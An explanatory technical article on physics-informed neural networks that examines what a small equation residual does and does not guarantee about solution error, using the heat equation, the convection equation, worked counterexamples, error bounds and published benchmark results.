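# Checking physics-informed neural networks against their governing equations: what the residual shows, and whether it makes the model interpretable

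## What a physics-informed neural network is and what its residual measures

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a neural network trained both to fit data and to satisfy a known law of physics. The law is expressed as a differential equation, called the governing equation, which relates a physical quantity such as temperature to its rates of change in space and time. The network takes a position and a time as input and outputs the value of the quantity at that point. A PINN can learn this function from few measurements, where an ordinary network would need many, because the equation supplies much of the missing information. Engineers and scientists use PINNs in fields such as heat transfer, solid mechanics and biomedical modelling.

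Anyone with a trained PINN can substitute its output into the governing equation and compute the difference between the two sides. This difference is called the residual, and it is zero everywhere for an exact solution.

Researchers often offer this check as an answer to the complaint that neural networks are black boxes. A network is a formula with thousands or more adjustable numbers, called weights, and a person can learn very little from reading them. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) contrasts neural networks with polynomial and kernel-based models, whose structure is easier to interpret. According to *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026), black-box models do well when accuracy is the only aim but often fall short when scientists need the reasons behind a prediction, whether to gain insight or to trust it.

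The complaint combines two separate questions, whether the output is right and whether anyone understands how the network produces it. The answer to one can be yes when the answer to the other is no. Most people who use a pocket calculator get correct square roots without knowing how it computes them, and a one-line formula can be easy to understand but wrong.

The residual helps show whether the output is right. Computing it requires only the function that the network represents and that function's derivatives, not the weights themselves. A table of values, a textbook formula or a quite different network would have the same residual if it represented the same function. *Discovering Scaling Exponents with Physics-Informed Müntz-Szász Networks* (2026) gives the example of solutions near a sharp corner of a domain. For many equations, these solutions behave like a power of the distance from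 the corner, with an exponent that classical theory predicts. A PINN can approximate such a solution closely, with a residual that goes to zero, without containing the exponent in readable form. A researcher then has to fit a power law to the output, which introduces its own errors. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes PINNs as black boxes "at the feature level", and *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics* (2026) calls their internal representations largely opaque.

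### Building one for the heat equation

Take a thin metal bar of length 1, with insulation along its sides and both ends at temperature zero. Write u(x,t) for the temperature at position x and time t. In suitable units the governing equation is

u_t = u_xx, for 0 < x < 1 and 0 < t < T.

Here u_t is the rate at which the temperature changes over time, and u_xx is the curvature of the temperature profile along the bar. At a hot spot the profile curves downwards, so the temperature there falls. The problem also needs a starting profile, u(x,0) = u₀(x), and the boundary values u(0,t) = u(1,t) = 0.

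A PINN replaces the unknown u by a network û(x,t). With a single layer of H neurons it has the form

û(x,t) = Σ vᵢ tanh(wᵢx + aᵢt + bᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, H,

where the v, w, a and b are the weights. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one such layer into the next. The weights start as random numbers, so at first û is an arbitrary smooth surface with no relation to the bar.

Because û is an explicit formula, the chain rule gives its derivatives exactly. For the single layer, û_t is the sum of vᵢaᵢ tanh′ and û_xx is the sum of vᵢwᵢ² tanh″, each at the same argument as before. For deeper networks, software applies the chain rule layer by layer, a procedure known as automatic differentiation. It needs no grid and makes no finite-difference approximation. The residual

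r(x,t) = û_t − û_xx

is therefore available at any chosen point, up to rounding error.

No computer can evaluate it at every point, so the user picks a finite set, the collocation points, and scatters them over the rectangle of positions and times. Training then lowers a single number, the loss:

Loss = mean of r² over the collocation points
 + w_b × mean of û² at sampled points on the two ends
 + w₀ × mean of (û − u₀)² at sampled points at time zero
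 + w_d × mean of (û − measured temperature)² at the sensors, if there are any.

In their review of the theory, *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models*, De Ryck and Mishra (2024) write the loss this way, with adjustable weights on the boundary and initial terms. The user has to choose those weights because the residual is a temperature per unit of time, the boundary misfit is a temperature, and the physics doesn't determine how to weight one relative to the other.

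An optimisation algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. It may stop at a poor local minimum. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, stated that no theory guarantees that the algorithm will reach the global minimum.

Those three researchers gave PINNs their name and modern form in two 2017 preprints, which became a much-cited article in the *Journal of Computational Physics* in 2019. Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis had already trained a network by minimising squared residuals at a set of points in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations* (1998). They built the initial and boundary values into the formula for the approximate solution, so the network could not violate them. For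 the bar, one could write û(x,t) = u₀(x) + t·x(1−x)·N(x,t), which has the right values at time zero and at both ends whatever the network N outputs. Their networks had ten hidden neurons. For equations in two variables, they trained on 100 grid points and compared the output with the known solution at 900 others.

Raissi and colleagues used larger networks and general-purpose software. Their first example was Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid motion in which a smooth wave steepens into a nearly vertical front. They trained a network with 3,021 parameters on 100 initial and boundary values and 10,000 collocation points. After about a minute on one graphics card, its relative error against the exact solution was 0.00067. The error did not shrink steadily as they added collocation points. With the same 100 values, it was 0.066 for 2,000 points, 0.27 for 4,000 and 0.0072 for 6,000.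 They could measure these errors because Burgers' equation has an exact solution. In most applications there is none, and the user sees only the loss.

All of this concerns the forward problem, in which the equation, the starting state and the boundary values are known and the solution is not. In an inverse problem, part of the equation or its data is missing and has to be inferred from measurements of the solution. If the bar obeys u_t = D·u_xx with an unknown conductivity D, the user makes D adjustable, and training changes it along with the network's weights. In *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017), the same three researchers used this method to recover the two coefficients of Burgers' equation from 2,000 scattered values of the solution. The errors were 0.1% for the coefficient of the steepening term and 0.5% for the viscosity. With 10% noise added, the error in the steepening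 coefficient stayed at 0.1%, but the error in the viscosity rose to 6.4%. With only 500 values and no noise, the viscosity was off by 13.9%.

The unknown can also be the starting state. De Ryck and Mishra mention heat-transfer problems in which the boundary is the hottest place and too hot for a sensor. The engineer then has only interior measurements and has to reconstruct the whole temperature field from those and the heat equation.

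### From the sampled residual to the real system

Someone who reports a small residual usually wants to conclude that the network's output is close to what happens in the physical system. That conclusion has to pass through four quantities:

1. the sampled residual, at the collocation points or at fresh test points, which the computer gives directly;
2. the full residual, over the whole domain, including the gaps between the sampled points;
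3. the solution error, the distance between the network's output and the true solution of the governing equation;
4. the disagreement with the real system, which also includes the model error, that is, the difference between the assumed equation and what the system does.

A small sampled residual does not by itself guarantee a small full residual, nor does a small full residual guarantee a small solution error, so each step needs its own argument. Mishra and Molinaro, in *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2020), derived a general estimate of the solution error from the sampled residual. It relies on a limit on what the sampling can miss and on a property of the equation called stability. De Ryck and Mishra also treat the two steps as separate questions, and they call a small full residual "a priori meaningless", since the user cares about the solution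 error.

A PINN's residual measures how closely its output satisfies the chosen equation, not how well that equation describes the physical system. Suppose a PINN solves the heat equation, u_t = u_xx, for a bar whose insulation is poor. Heat leaks out through the sides, so the real temperature obeys u_t = u_xx − u and is e^(−t) times the one the heat equation predicts. Even if the PINN solves the heat equation perfectly, with a residual of zero everywhere, its temperatures at time 1 are about 2.7 times the real ones. Detecting this error requires measurements of the bar.

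In an inverse problem, the mistake may not be detectable even from the measurements. If the leaky bar starts with the profile sin(πx), its temperature is e^(−(π²+1)t)·sin(πx), which is also an exact solution of u_t = D·u_xx with D = 1 + 1/π², or about 1.10. An inverse PINN with no leakage term can therefore fit every reading, reach a residual of zero and return a conductivity that is 10% too high. A second experiment with a more sharply curved starting profile would show that something was wrong, because fitting it would require a different D. *VERaiPHY* (2026), on the validation of AI methods in physics, states that a PINN can in principle predict beyond the range of its training data, but that users should always validate such predictions and attach uncertainty estimates.

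### A corner between the sampled points

The passage from the sampled residual to the full residual can fail in the simplest differential equation there is. Consider

φ″ = 0 on the interval (−1, 1), with φ = 0 at both ends.

A function whose second derivative is zero everywhere is a straight line, and a straight line that is zero at both ends is zero throughout, so the only solution is φ = 0.

The tent-shaped function α(1 − |x|) rises linearly from zero at x = −1 to α at x = 0, then falls linearly back to zero at x = 1. It has the right boundary values. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. If no collocation point lies exactly at x = 0, every sampled residual is zero and so is the loss. The error is α, which can be arbitrarily large. *ASTRAL* (Fanaskov, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and credits it to Muzalevsky and Repin.

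A PINN with a smooth activation function such as tanh cannot have a corner, but it can have a rounded one. One example replaces |x| with δ·ln cosh(x/δ), which follows |x| closely except within about δ of zero, and shifts the result so that it still vanishes at the ends. Two neurons with the common activation function ln(1 + e^z) reproduce this curve exactly. With δ = 0.001, its height at the centre is 0.999α. If the collocation points are 0.02 apart and the nearest ones to zero lie at −0.01 and 0.01, the residual at those two points is about 0.000008α, while at x = 0, between them, it is 1,000α.

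*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) constructs a sequence of such functions. Each is zero at its evenly spaced sample points and rises to 1 between them. As the number of points grows, the function gets steeper, and the training error stays at zero while the true error never falls below 1. Adding points therefore does not help if the function can become steeper at the same time. Limiting how fast the residual can vary does help. If its slope is nowhere larger than L and the widest gap between points is h, then the residual in the gaps exceeds the largest sampled value by at most L·h. For the rounded tent, L is about 770,000α and L·h about 15,000α, so a user who computed this limit would see that the tiny sampled values do not rule out a large residual between the points.

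Most users instead evaluate the residual at fresh random points, which is simpler. This works well in one dimension. Of 10,000 random points in (−1, 1), about ten fall within 0.001 of the rounded corner, and their residuals are enormous. The method is much less reliable in three space dimensions plus time. A trouble spot that spans a hundredth of the domain in each of the four directions fills one hundred-millionth of the volume, so 10,000 random points have about one chance in 10,000 of hitting it.

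Fanaskov and colleagues concede that training may never produce functions as contrived as the tent. They therefore also trained PINNs on 100 diffusion equations with randomly chosen coefficients and compared maps of the residual and the error, which had an average correlation of 0.22. An alternative indicator, computed from a second network output that approximates the flux, reached 0.82. The places where the residual is large are therefore a poor guide to where the solution is wrong. The overall size of the residual may still limit the overall size of the error, depending on the equation.

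### How large an error a given residual allows

We can settle the matter completely for the simple equation u′ = λu, where λ is a fixed number and the starting value u(0) is known. The solution decays if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive.

Let û be the output of a PINN and r = û′ − λû its residual. Write e = û − u for the solution error. Subtracting u′ = λu from û′ = λû + r gives

e′ = λe + r.

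The error thus obeys the same equation as the solution, with the residual as a source that feeds it. Assume that the network has the exact starting value, so that e(0) = 0. Multiplying both sides by e^(−λt) turns the equation into (e^(−λt)·e)′ = e^(−λt)·r, and integrating from 0 to t gives

e(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(λ(t−s))·r(s) ds.

Every bit of residual at an earlier time s enters the error and then shrinks or grows at the rate λ until time t. If |r| is at most ε over the whole interval, the error at time 1 is at most

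ε·(e^λ − 1)/λ.

A residual that equals ε throughout produces exactly this error, so the bound cannot be tightened without further information. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) uses the same integral and applies it repeatedly for higher-order equations. The factor multiplying ε is the problem's stability constant.

| λ | Largest error at time 1 | Limit if one ignores the sign of λ |
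|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.10 ε | 2,203 ε |
| −1 | 0.63 ε | 1.72 ε |
| 1 | 1.72 ε | 1.72 ε |
| 10 | 2,203 ε | 2,203 ε |

The right-hand column is there because a common textbook estimate, Grönwall's inequality, uses only the size of λ. Mukherjee and colleagues obtain a bound of this kind for general systems of ordinary differential equations and warn that it is of little practical use except over short time spans. For a strongly decaying system, the bound overstates the possible error by a factor of more than 20,000.

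For λ = 10, a solution of u′ = λu that starts at 1 reaches about 22,000 at time 1, so an error of 2,203ε is only about 0.1ε relative to the solution. But the solution need not grow along with the error. The equation u′ = λ(u − cos t) − sin t, with u(0) = 1, has the solution u = cos t for every λ. Its error still obeys e′ = λe + r, because the added terms cancel when the exact equation is subtracted from the network's. If the residual is at most 0.001, the error at time 1 is at most 0.0006 for λ = −1 but can reach 2.2 for λ = 10, while the solution is 0.54 in both cases. Two PINNs can therefore have the same true solution and the same residual but very different errors.

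The size of a residual also depends on how the equation is written. Multiplying both sides by 1,000 leaves the solutions unchanged but makes every residual 1,000 times larger. Whether a residual of 0.001 is small or large therefore depends on the corresponding stability constant.

For the heat equation, the constant relating the residual to the error is favourable. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the error of û anywhere in the bar is at most the larger of the initial and boundary errors, plus T times the largest value of the full residual. The calculation for u′ = λu shows why. If the residual is a sine wave, r(t)·sin(kπx), the error has the same shape, and its height e obeys e′ = −k²π²e + r, which is the decaying case with λ = −k²π². At time 1, the factor relating the residual to the error is 0.10 for k = 1 and smaller for shorter waves.

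Solving the same equation backwards in time, to recover an earlier temperature from the present one, reverses the sign. The factor becomes about 1,960 for k = 1 and about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ for k = 2. A residual small enough to show that the forward solution is accurate therefore doesn't show that the backward solution is, even though the equation, the network and the formula for the residual are the same.

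Nonlinear equations are harder to check because the rate at which errors grow depends on the solution itself. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) shows that residual and error rise and fall together, but only under stability assumptions and in a neighbourhood of the solution. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in a box with periodic boundaries, De Ryck and Mishra give a bound on the squared error that contains the factor exp(T(2d²G + 1)), where d is the number of space dimensions and G is the steepest gradient of the true velocity. In two dimensions with T = 1, this factor is about 8,100 when G = 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ when G = 5. The actual error may be far below the bound, but a user who has only the PINN cannot calculate the bound without independent knowledge of G, because G is a property of the true flow.

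## The convection equation: a small residual and a wrong solution

The tent and its relatives are functions that someone constructed on purpose. PINNs also fail in ordinary training, and the usual example is the convection equation, which has a one-line solution:

u_t + βu_x = 0, for 0 < x < 2π and 0 < t < 1.

The convection equation describes a quantity that a steady flow carries along at speed β, such as dye in a stream, without spreading or fading. In the standard test, the starting profile is u(x,0) = sin x and the two ends have equal values, u(0,t) = u(2π,t), so whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. The exact solution is sin(x − βt), the starting wave moved a distance βt to the right. By time 1, the wave travels nearly five times round the interval for β = 30 and nearly eight times for β = 50.

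### The experiments of 2021

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained PINNs on this problem for a range of speeds. Their network had four layers of 50 neurons. They chose the collocation points at random and used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 2 and repeated each case at least ten times from different random weights.

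They measured the relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the size of the exact solution. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a relative error of 100%. The PINNs did well at low speeds, but their error was close to 100% for β above 10. The trained networks typically reproduced the wave only for a short time after the start.

One possible explanation was that the network was too small to represent a fast wave. To test this, Krishnapriyan and colleagues used curriculum training. They trained the same network at a low β, used the resulting weights to start training at a slightly higher β, and repeated this until they reached the target.

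| β | Relative error, trained directly | Relative error, curriculum training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

The network could therefore represent the solution, but direct training failed to find it, which Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed to the optimisation. When they plotted the loss for network weights near the trained ones, the surface was smooth at β = 1 but rugged at high speeds, where the optimiser had stopped in a local minimum with a very high loss. Changing the weight on the residual term did not fix the problem. Dividing the time span into ten segments and solving them in order reduced the error from 74% to 11% at β = 30 and from 83% to 24% at β = 40, a smaller improvement than the curriculum gave.

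A user who sees a high final loss can at least tell that something is wrong. In later experiments, the loss gave much less indication of failure. In *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling*, Daw, Bu and colleagues (2022) compared β = 10 with β = 50. The loss on the equation fell steadily in both cases, but the error fell only for β = 10. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported an average final loss of 0.0133 at β = 50, with a relative error of 76%.

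### Why training settles on zero

Unlike most machine learning models, a PINN for the convection equation is given the correct output for only some of its training points, those at time zero. Everywhere else, the residual tests whether neighbouring values fit together as the equation requires, and an output of zero passes that test as well as the true wave does. Daw and colleagues therefore proposed that the correct values have to spread from time zero to later times during training. If the output at later times settles on zero first, it pulls neighbouring values towards zero too, and the correct values can't spread any further. They call this propagation failure.

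The residual is low where the network has learned the wave and also where it outputs zero, but very high in the narrow strip between those regions. Daw and colleagues tracked the skewness and kurtosis of the residuals, which become large when a few points account for most of the residual. Both rose sharply during training at β = 50 and stayed fairly low at β = 10. In the failed run, the highest residuals lay in one corner of the domain, where the wave had stopped spreading.

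Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, explain why the optimiser tends towards outputs such as zero. A fixed point is a state in which a system stays unchanged, such as a pendulum hanging at rest. A network that outputs a fixed point has a residual of zero, and small changes to its weights raise the residual only slightly. The residual part of the loss therefore has a minimum at each fixed point, and only the initial and boundary terms penalise that output.

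Longer time spans make this worse. Rohrhofer and colleagues trained 100 small networks on a frictionless pendulum released at 100 degrees. All 100 succeeded for a span of 2.5 seconds and 90 succeeded for 5 seconds, but for 7.5 seconds all 100 failed, drifting to the rest position.

A better optimiser does not always help, because a wrong solution can have the lower loss. Rohrhofer and colleagues showed this with the equation y′ = y(1 − y²), for which zero is an unstable fixed point. If y starts at 0.001, the true solution grows to about 0.999 by time 10. A network that stays at 0.001 throughout is almost completely wrong by then, yet its residual is only about 0.001 and its mean squared residual about one millionth. The true solution has a residual of zero, but a finite network only approximates it, and the approximation may well have a larger residual than the wrong solution. In their experiments,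 when the starting value was close enough to zero, networks that stayed near zero reached a lower loss than networks first guided to the true solution by ten exact values.

### A wave that fades away

A short calculation shows how little a serious error can add to the residual of the convection equation. Take β = 30 and the field

û(x,t) = (1 − t)·sin(x − 30t).

It has the right starting values, its two ends match, and it moves at the right speed. But its height shrinks steadily, and at time 1 the wave has vanished. Its derivatives give

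û_t = −sin(x − 30t) − 30(1 − t)·cos(x − 30t),
30û_x = 30(1 − t)·cos(x − 30t).

The cosine terms cancel in the sum, so the residual is −sin(x − 30t), with a mean square of 0.5. For the exact solution, u_t and 30u_x are each a cosine wave of amplitude 30, with a mean square of 450, so the mean squared residual is about 0.1% of that of either term. A user could easily mistake this for a good result, although the relative error is 100% at time 1 and 58% over the whole domain.

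Comparing the residual with the size of the terms is misleading because the terms grow with the speed β. At β = 1, the same fading wave has the same residual, but each term has a mean square of 0.5, so the residual would not look small.

### A threshold from the error bound

The same subtraction as for u′ = λu shows which residual is small enough. For the solution error e it gives e_t + βe_x = r. Now follow a point that moves with the wave, x = x₀ + βt. Along this path the rate of change of e is e_t + βe_x, which is exactly r. The error at time t is therefore the error at the start of the path plus the residual added up along it:

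|e(x,t)| ≤ largest initial error + ∫₀ᵗ max|r(·,s)| ds.

The error in the convection equation neither grows nor decays by itself, unlike the error for u′ = λu. The fading wave's residual has height 1 at all times, so the bound allows an error of t at time t, which is the actual error. To keep the error at time 1 to at most 0.01, a user can require a residual of at most 0.01 throughout. A sine-wave residual of height 0.01 has a mean square of 0.00005, which is 10,000 times smaller than that of the fading wave's residual and about one ten-millionth of the mean square of the equation's terms.

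The bound does not depend on the speed β if the two ends of the output match exactly. If they don't, the mismatch enters the error each time the path passes the end of the interval, up to five times for β = 30 and eight times for β = 50.

A similar bound holds for the mean squared residual, though some other equations need a stricter measure. If the initial and boundary values are exact and the mean square of the full residual is R, the relative error at any time up to 1 is at most √(2R). This bound reaches 100% at R = 0.5, which is the fading wave's value, so any field that starts with the right wave and loses it completely by time 1 must have a mean squared residual at least that large.

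The bound applies to the full residual, but the sampled residual can be far smaller, as with the rounded tent. A field that follows the exact solution and then drops to zero between two rows of a collocation grid has zero residual at every collocation point.

### Choosing between two solutions by their residuals

A large residual need not mean a large error. Add a fine ripple to the exact solution for β = 30:

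û = sin(x − 30t) + 0.001·sin(100x).

The error is never more than 0.001. But the ripple's derivative is 100 times as large as the ripple, and the equation multiplies it by 30, so the residual is 3·cos(100x). Its mean square is 4.5, nine times that of the fading wave. Anyone who chose the solution with the smaller residual would therefore pick the fading wave over the nearly perfect one.

Koyamada (2026), in *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks*, found errors of this kind in trained networks. Koyamada fitted networks to values of e^x between −2 and 2, with no equation in the loss. In one case the typical error was 0.005 in the values but 0.85 in the second derivative. The largest error in the second derivative was 6.9, although its true value is never above 7.4. Varying the number of training points from 32 to 512 made no consistent difference. Such a network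 could have a large residual on an equation that contains a second derivative, even though its values are accurate.

In the opposite case, the residual is close to zero but the solution is wrong. In *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation*, Koyamada and Ohtani (2026) studied a steady heat-conduction problem with a known solution. They trained a PINN mainly to reduce the residual, and another network only on temperatures from the exact solution. The PINN's residual fell almost to zero, but its temperatures were less accurate than the other network's. They call this "residual hallucination" and show it in a picture, without reporting error values.

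The comparison favours the data-only network, which learned from the exact solution. It also doesn't show which part of the check failed. The governing equation here is Laplace's equation, whose solutions take their highest and lowest values on the boundary. If a PINN's residual is exactly zero, its error also satisfies Laplace's equation, so the error can't be larger inside the domain than on the boundary. This PINN must have had wrong boundary values or a residual that was not negligible everywhere. A user could have checked for either fault without knowing the exact solution.

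Koyamada and Ohtani recommend building the output mostly from Trefftz functions, which satisfy the governing equation exactly, and adding a network for small corrections. For the convection equation, every smooth function of x − βt is an exact solution, so the model would only have to fit the starting profile. They tested the method on the magnetic field of a fusion device. An ordinary PINN with about the same mean squared error produced field lines that crossed the surfaces they should stay on, while the Trefftz version's lines stayed on them. The method requires exact solutions, which are much harder to find for most nonlinear equations.

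The ranking can also be wrong when the reported residual leaves out part of the problem. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, split equations in two by introducing a second unknown, such as q for the gradient of u. One version of each solver computed q from u. The second version predicted q separately, with only a small penalty (weight 0.001) for differing from the gradient. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, the second version had the lower residual in the main equation even though its q was not the gradient of its u. The main equation is easier to satisfy when q doesn't have to match the gradient, so a fair comparison has to include the residual of every equation.

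### Remedies and how well they work

Several remedies change where or when the network has to satisfy the equation. Causal weighting gives the residual at later times little weight until the residual at earlier times is small, so that training follows the direction in which the wave travels. Adaptive sampling places more collocation points where the residual is high. In the version that Daw and colleagues propose, the points with an above-average residual stay for the next training step, and new random points replace the rest. They compared these methods using 1,000 collocation points and 300,000 training steps:

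| Method | Relative error, β = 30 | Relative error, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed collocation points | 107.5% | 108.7% |
| New random points at every step | 1.35% | 56.9% |
| Curriculum training | 2.65% | 31.5% |
| Causal weighting, new random points | 23.8% | 73.2% |
| Keeping the high-residual points | 0.78% | 1.98% |

At β = 30, redrawing the points is enough to remove almost all the error, which suggests that the residual had been large between the fixed points, where it went unnoticed. At β = 50, redrawing is unreliable. The average error was 24% after 150,000 steps and rose to 57% after another 150,000. Causal weighting does poorly here partly because there are few points. Daw and colleagues found that it reaches the correct solution with many more.

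Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on β = 50, where plain PINNs still fail. *PhysicsFormer* (2026) reports a relative error approaching 100% for a plain PINN and accurate predictions from a network with an attention mechanism that relates values at different times to one another.

Xu and colleagues kept the plain network but changed its numerical precision. Deep-learning software normally stores numbers in single precision, with about seven significant digits, and L-BFGS stops when its steps become too small to register. They took a failed network, switched to double precision, which has about sixteen digits, and continued training for 2,000 iterations. The loss fell only a little further, but the error dropped steeply. This contradicts the explanation from 2021, since a network trapped in a local minimum could not have reached the solution by steadily reducing its loss. With double precision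 from the start, the average relative error was 0.72%.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, give a different diagnosis. They evaluated the loss at 10,000 random test points as well as at the training points. In failed runs, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed high, and plots showed the residual dipping at the collocation points and rising between them. Double precision did not prevent this. On the related wave equation, double precision worked with 10,201 grid points but failed with 144.

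Their remedy is to penalise the rate at which the residual changes in space and time. This limits how far the residual can rise between the collocation points, as in the bound L·h. With this penalty and double precision, a plain network reached a relative error of 0.00054% using 800 points in total, compared with about 10,400 for Xu and colleagues. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights also prevented the failure, even in single precision, but gave a less accurate solution.

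The formula √(2R) gives a rough test of both diagnoses. The table shows its values for the published losses at β = 50, treating each loss as if it were the mean square of the full residual. PINNsFormer and PINNMamba are networks that treat successive times as a sequence.

| Method | Final loss | √(2 × loss) | Measured relative error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PINN, single precision | 0.0133 | 16% | 76% | Xu and colleagues |
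| PINNsFormer | 0.0009 | 4.2% | 4.4% | Xu and colleagues |
| PINNMamba | 0.0001 | 1.4% | 2.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| Plain PINN, double precision | 0.000005 | 0.32% | 0.72% | Xu and colleagues |
| Plain PINN, double precision and slope penalty | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0009% | 0.0005% | Andersen and Matsubara |

The estimate is within a factor of about two of the measured error for the four successful methods, but the failed PINN's error is nearly five times its estimate. Either the PINN's loss must have underestimated the full residual, as Andersen and Matsubara's diagnosis implies, or a mismatch at the ends must have built up over the eight passes. The loss of 0.0133 was also too large to ensure an accurate solution, because it allows an error of 16% even if it reflected the full residual.

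Averages like these can hide large differences between runs. He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, tested double precision and PINNMamba under matched conditions, with five random starts for each combination. They fixed their main evaluation rules before expanding the study and counted a run as successful if its relative error was below 5%.

At β = 50, the plain PINN succeeded in none of five runs in single precision and one of five in double precision. Three of the other double-precision runs ended with errors between 5% and 8%, whereas every single-precision run ended at 80% or more, so the improvement was larger than the success count suggests. The fifth double-precision run still had an error of 74%. PINNMamba succeeded in two of five runs in single precision and three of five in double. It never succeeded without an extra loss term that penalises disagreement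 between overlapping sequences, so the architecture alone was not enough. Switching PINNMamba to double precision cut the error from 55% to 0.5% for one random start and raised it from 5% to 129% for another.

He and Yuan did not test the slope penalty, so we don't know how reliably it works across random starts under their conditions. With the methods they did test, one successful run doesn't guarantee that the next will succeed. For this equation, though, a user can check each run without the exact solution. An error of 129% is possible only if the initial misfit, the mismatches at the ends and the residual along the wave's path add up to an equally large total, which a dense enough set of fresh test points will reveal.

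## Optimal control and shock waves: when the average squared residual is the wrong measure

A residual has a value at every point of the domain, and a norm condenses those values into one number that measures the residual's overall size. The Lᵖ norm raises the absolute value of the residual to the power p, averages the result over the domain and takes the p-th root. For p = 2 this is the root mean square, which most PINN training minimises. As p grows, the Lᵖ norm approaches the largest absolute value of the residual, called the maximum norm.

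The choice of norm matters most when a large violation occupies a small part of the domain. Suppose a ten-dimensional problem has a residual of 100 inside a cube a tenth as wide as the domain in every direction, and zero elsewhere. The cube fills one ten-billionth of the volume. The L² norm is 0.001, the L¹⁰ norm is 10 and the maximum is 100.

### Steering a noisy system

Problems with this many dimensions are common in optimal control, where someone steers a system that random noise also disturbs and tries to keep the expected cost low. An investor who adjusts a portfolio of n assets is one example. The value function u(x,t) is the lowest expected cost from state x at time t onwards, and its gradient gives the best way to steer. It satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which in a simple case is

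u_t + Δu − |∇u|² = 0, with u(x,T) = g(x).

Here Δu is the sum of the second derivatives in all n directions and accounts for the noise. The squared gradient accounts for the steering, and g is the cost of ending in state x. Classical methods need a grid whose size grows exponentially with n, so researchers have turned to neural networks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, studied which norms make a small residual meaningful for this equation. They call an equation stable in a given norm if its stability constant is finite when small residuals and boundary misfits are measured in that norm. They proved that this equation in n dimensions is stable in the Lᵖ norm when p is at least about n/2, provided the misfit at the final time is measured with an even higher power. They also proved that for p up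 to n/4 there are functions with exact final values, an arbitrarily small residual and an arbitrarily large error. The mean square corresponds to p = 2, so such functions exist in eight or more dimensions.

The reason is that a function that violates the equation is the exact value function of a different control problem, whose running cost has an extra term equal to the residual with its sign reversed. Suppose this extra term is a reward of K/δ² per unit of time inside a ball of radius δ, and zero elsewhere. The noise keeps pushing the state out of the ball, and the control cost of holding it inside also grows as 1/δ². If K is large enough, the best strategy is to steer the state into the ball and keep it there. The value function then drops by an amount proportional to 1/δ², both in the ball and at points from which the controller can reach it in time.

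The L² norm of this residual is proportional to δ^(n/2 − 2). In ten dimensions, halving the radius makes the norm eight times smaller and the error about four times larger. The ball hardly affects the average, but an optimal controller steers the system straight into it. This scaling suggests that the mean square fails in five or more dimensions, which agrees with the limit n/2 in the stability proof.

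The maximum norm avoids the problem. If the residual is at most ε everywhere, the extra cost can change the total by at most εT, so the error is at most εT plus the largest misfit at the final time. The norm must therefore be one in which the equation is stable.

### Searching for the worst points

Computing the maximum norm requires finding where the residual is largest. Wang and colleagues did this by adversarial training. At each training step for the 100-dimensional problem, they drew 100 random points in the domain and 100 at the final time. They moved each point 20 times in the direction that increased the squared residual or misfit, then adjusted the network's weights to reduce the loss at the new positions. They tested the method on the equation above with a known solution.

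| Training loss | Relative error, 100 dimensions | Relative error, 250 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean square at random points | 3.47% | 6.74% |
| L⁴ at random points | 2.42% | not reported |
| L⁸ at random points | 53.6% | not reported |
| L¹⁶ at random points | 113% | not reported |
| Adversarial training | 0.27% | 0.95% |

Simply raising the power made training fail. With a high power, a few points with large residuals dominate the average, and a random sample seldom contains them. The stability theorem guarantees a small error if the L¹⁶ norm is small enough and 16 is a high enough power for the dimension, but it doesn't guarantee that training will make the norm small.

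The theorem allows arbitrarily large errors when the residual is small, but it does not cover how large they usually are after training. The ordinary PINN's error was far smaller, at 3.47%. Adversarial training also had an advantage in computation. All methods made the same number of weight updates, but adversarial training used 20 extra rounds of computation per update to search for bad points. Still, three other remedies that kept the mean square had errors between 3% and 11% in 100 dimensions, so the search probably accounts for much of the improvement.

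Later work has extended the idea to other norms and losses. *KP-PINNs* (2025) proves stability, under the same definition, for a different loss norm. *Solving Hamiltonian Constraint Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which solves an equation from general relativity, adds a smooth approximation of the maximum to the mean square in its loss. It uses the same 20,000 interior points throughout training, so the loss would still miss a narrow violation between them.

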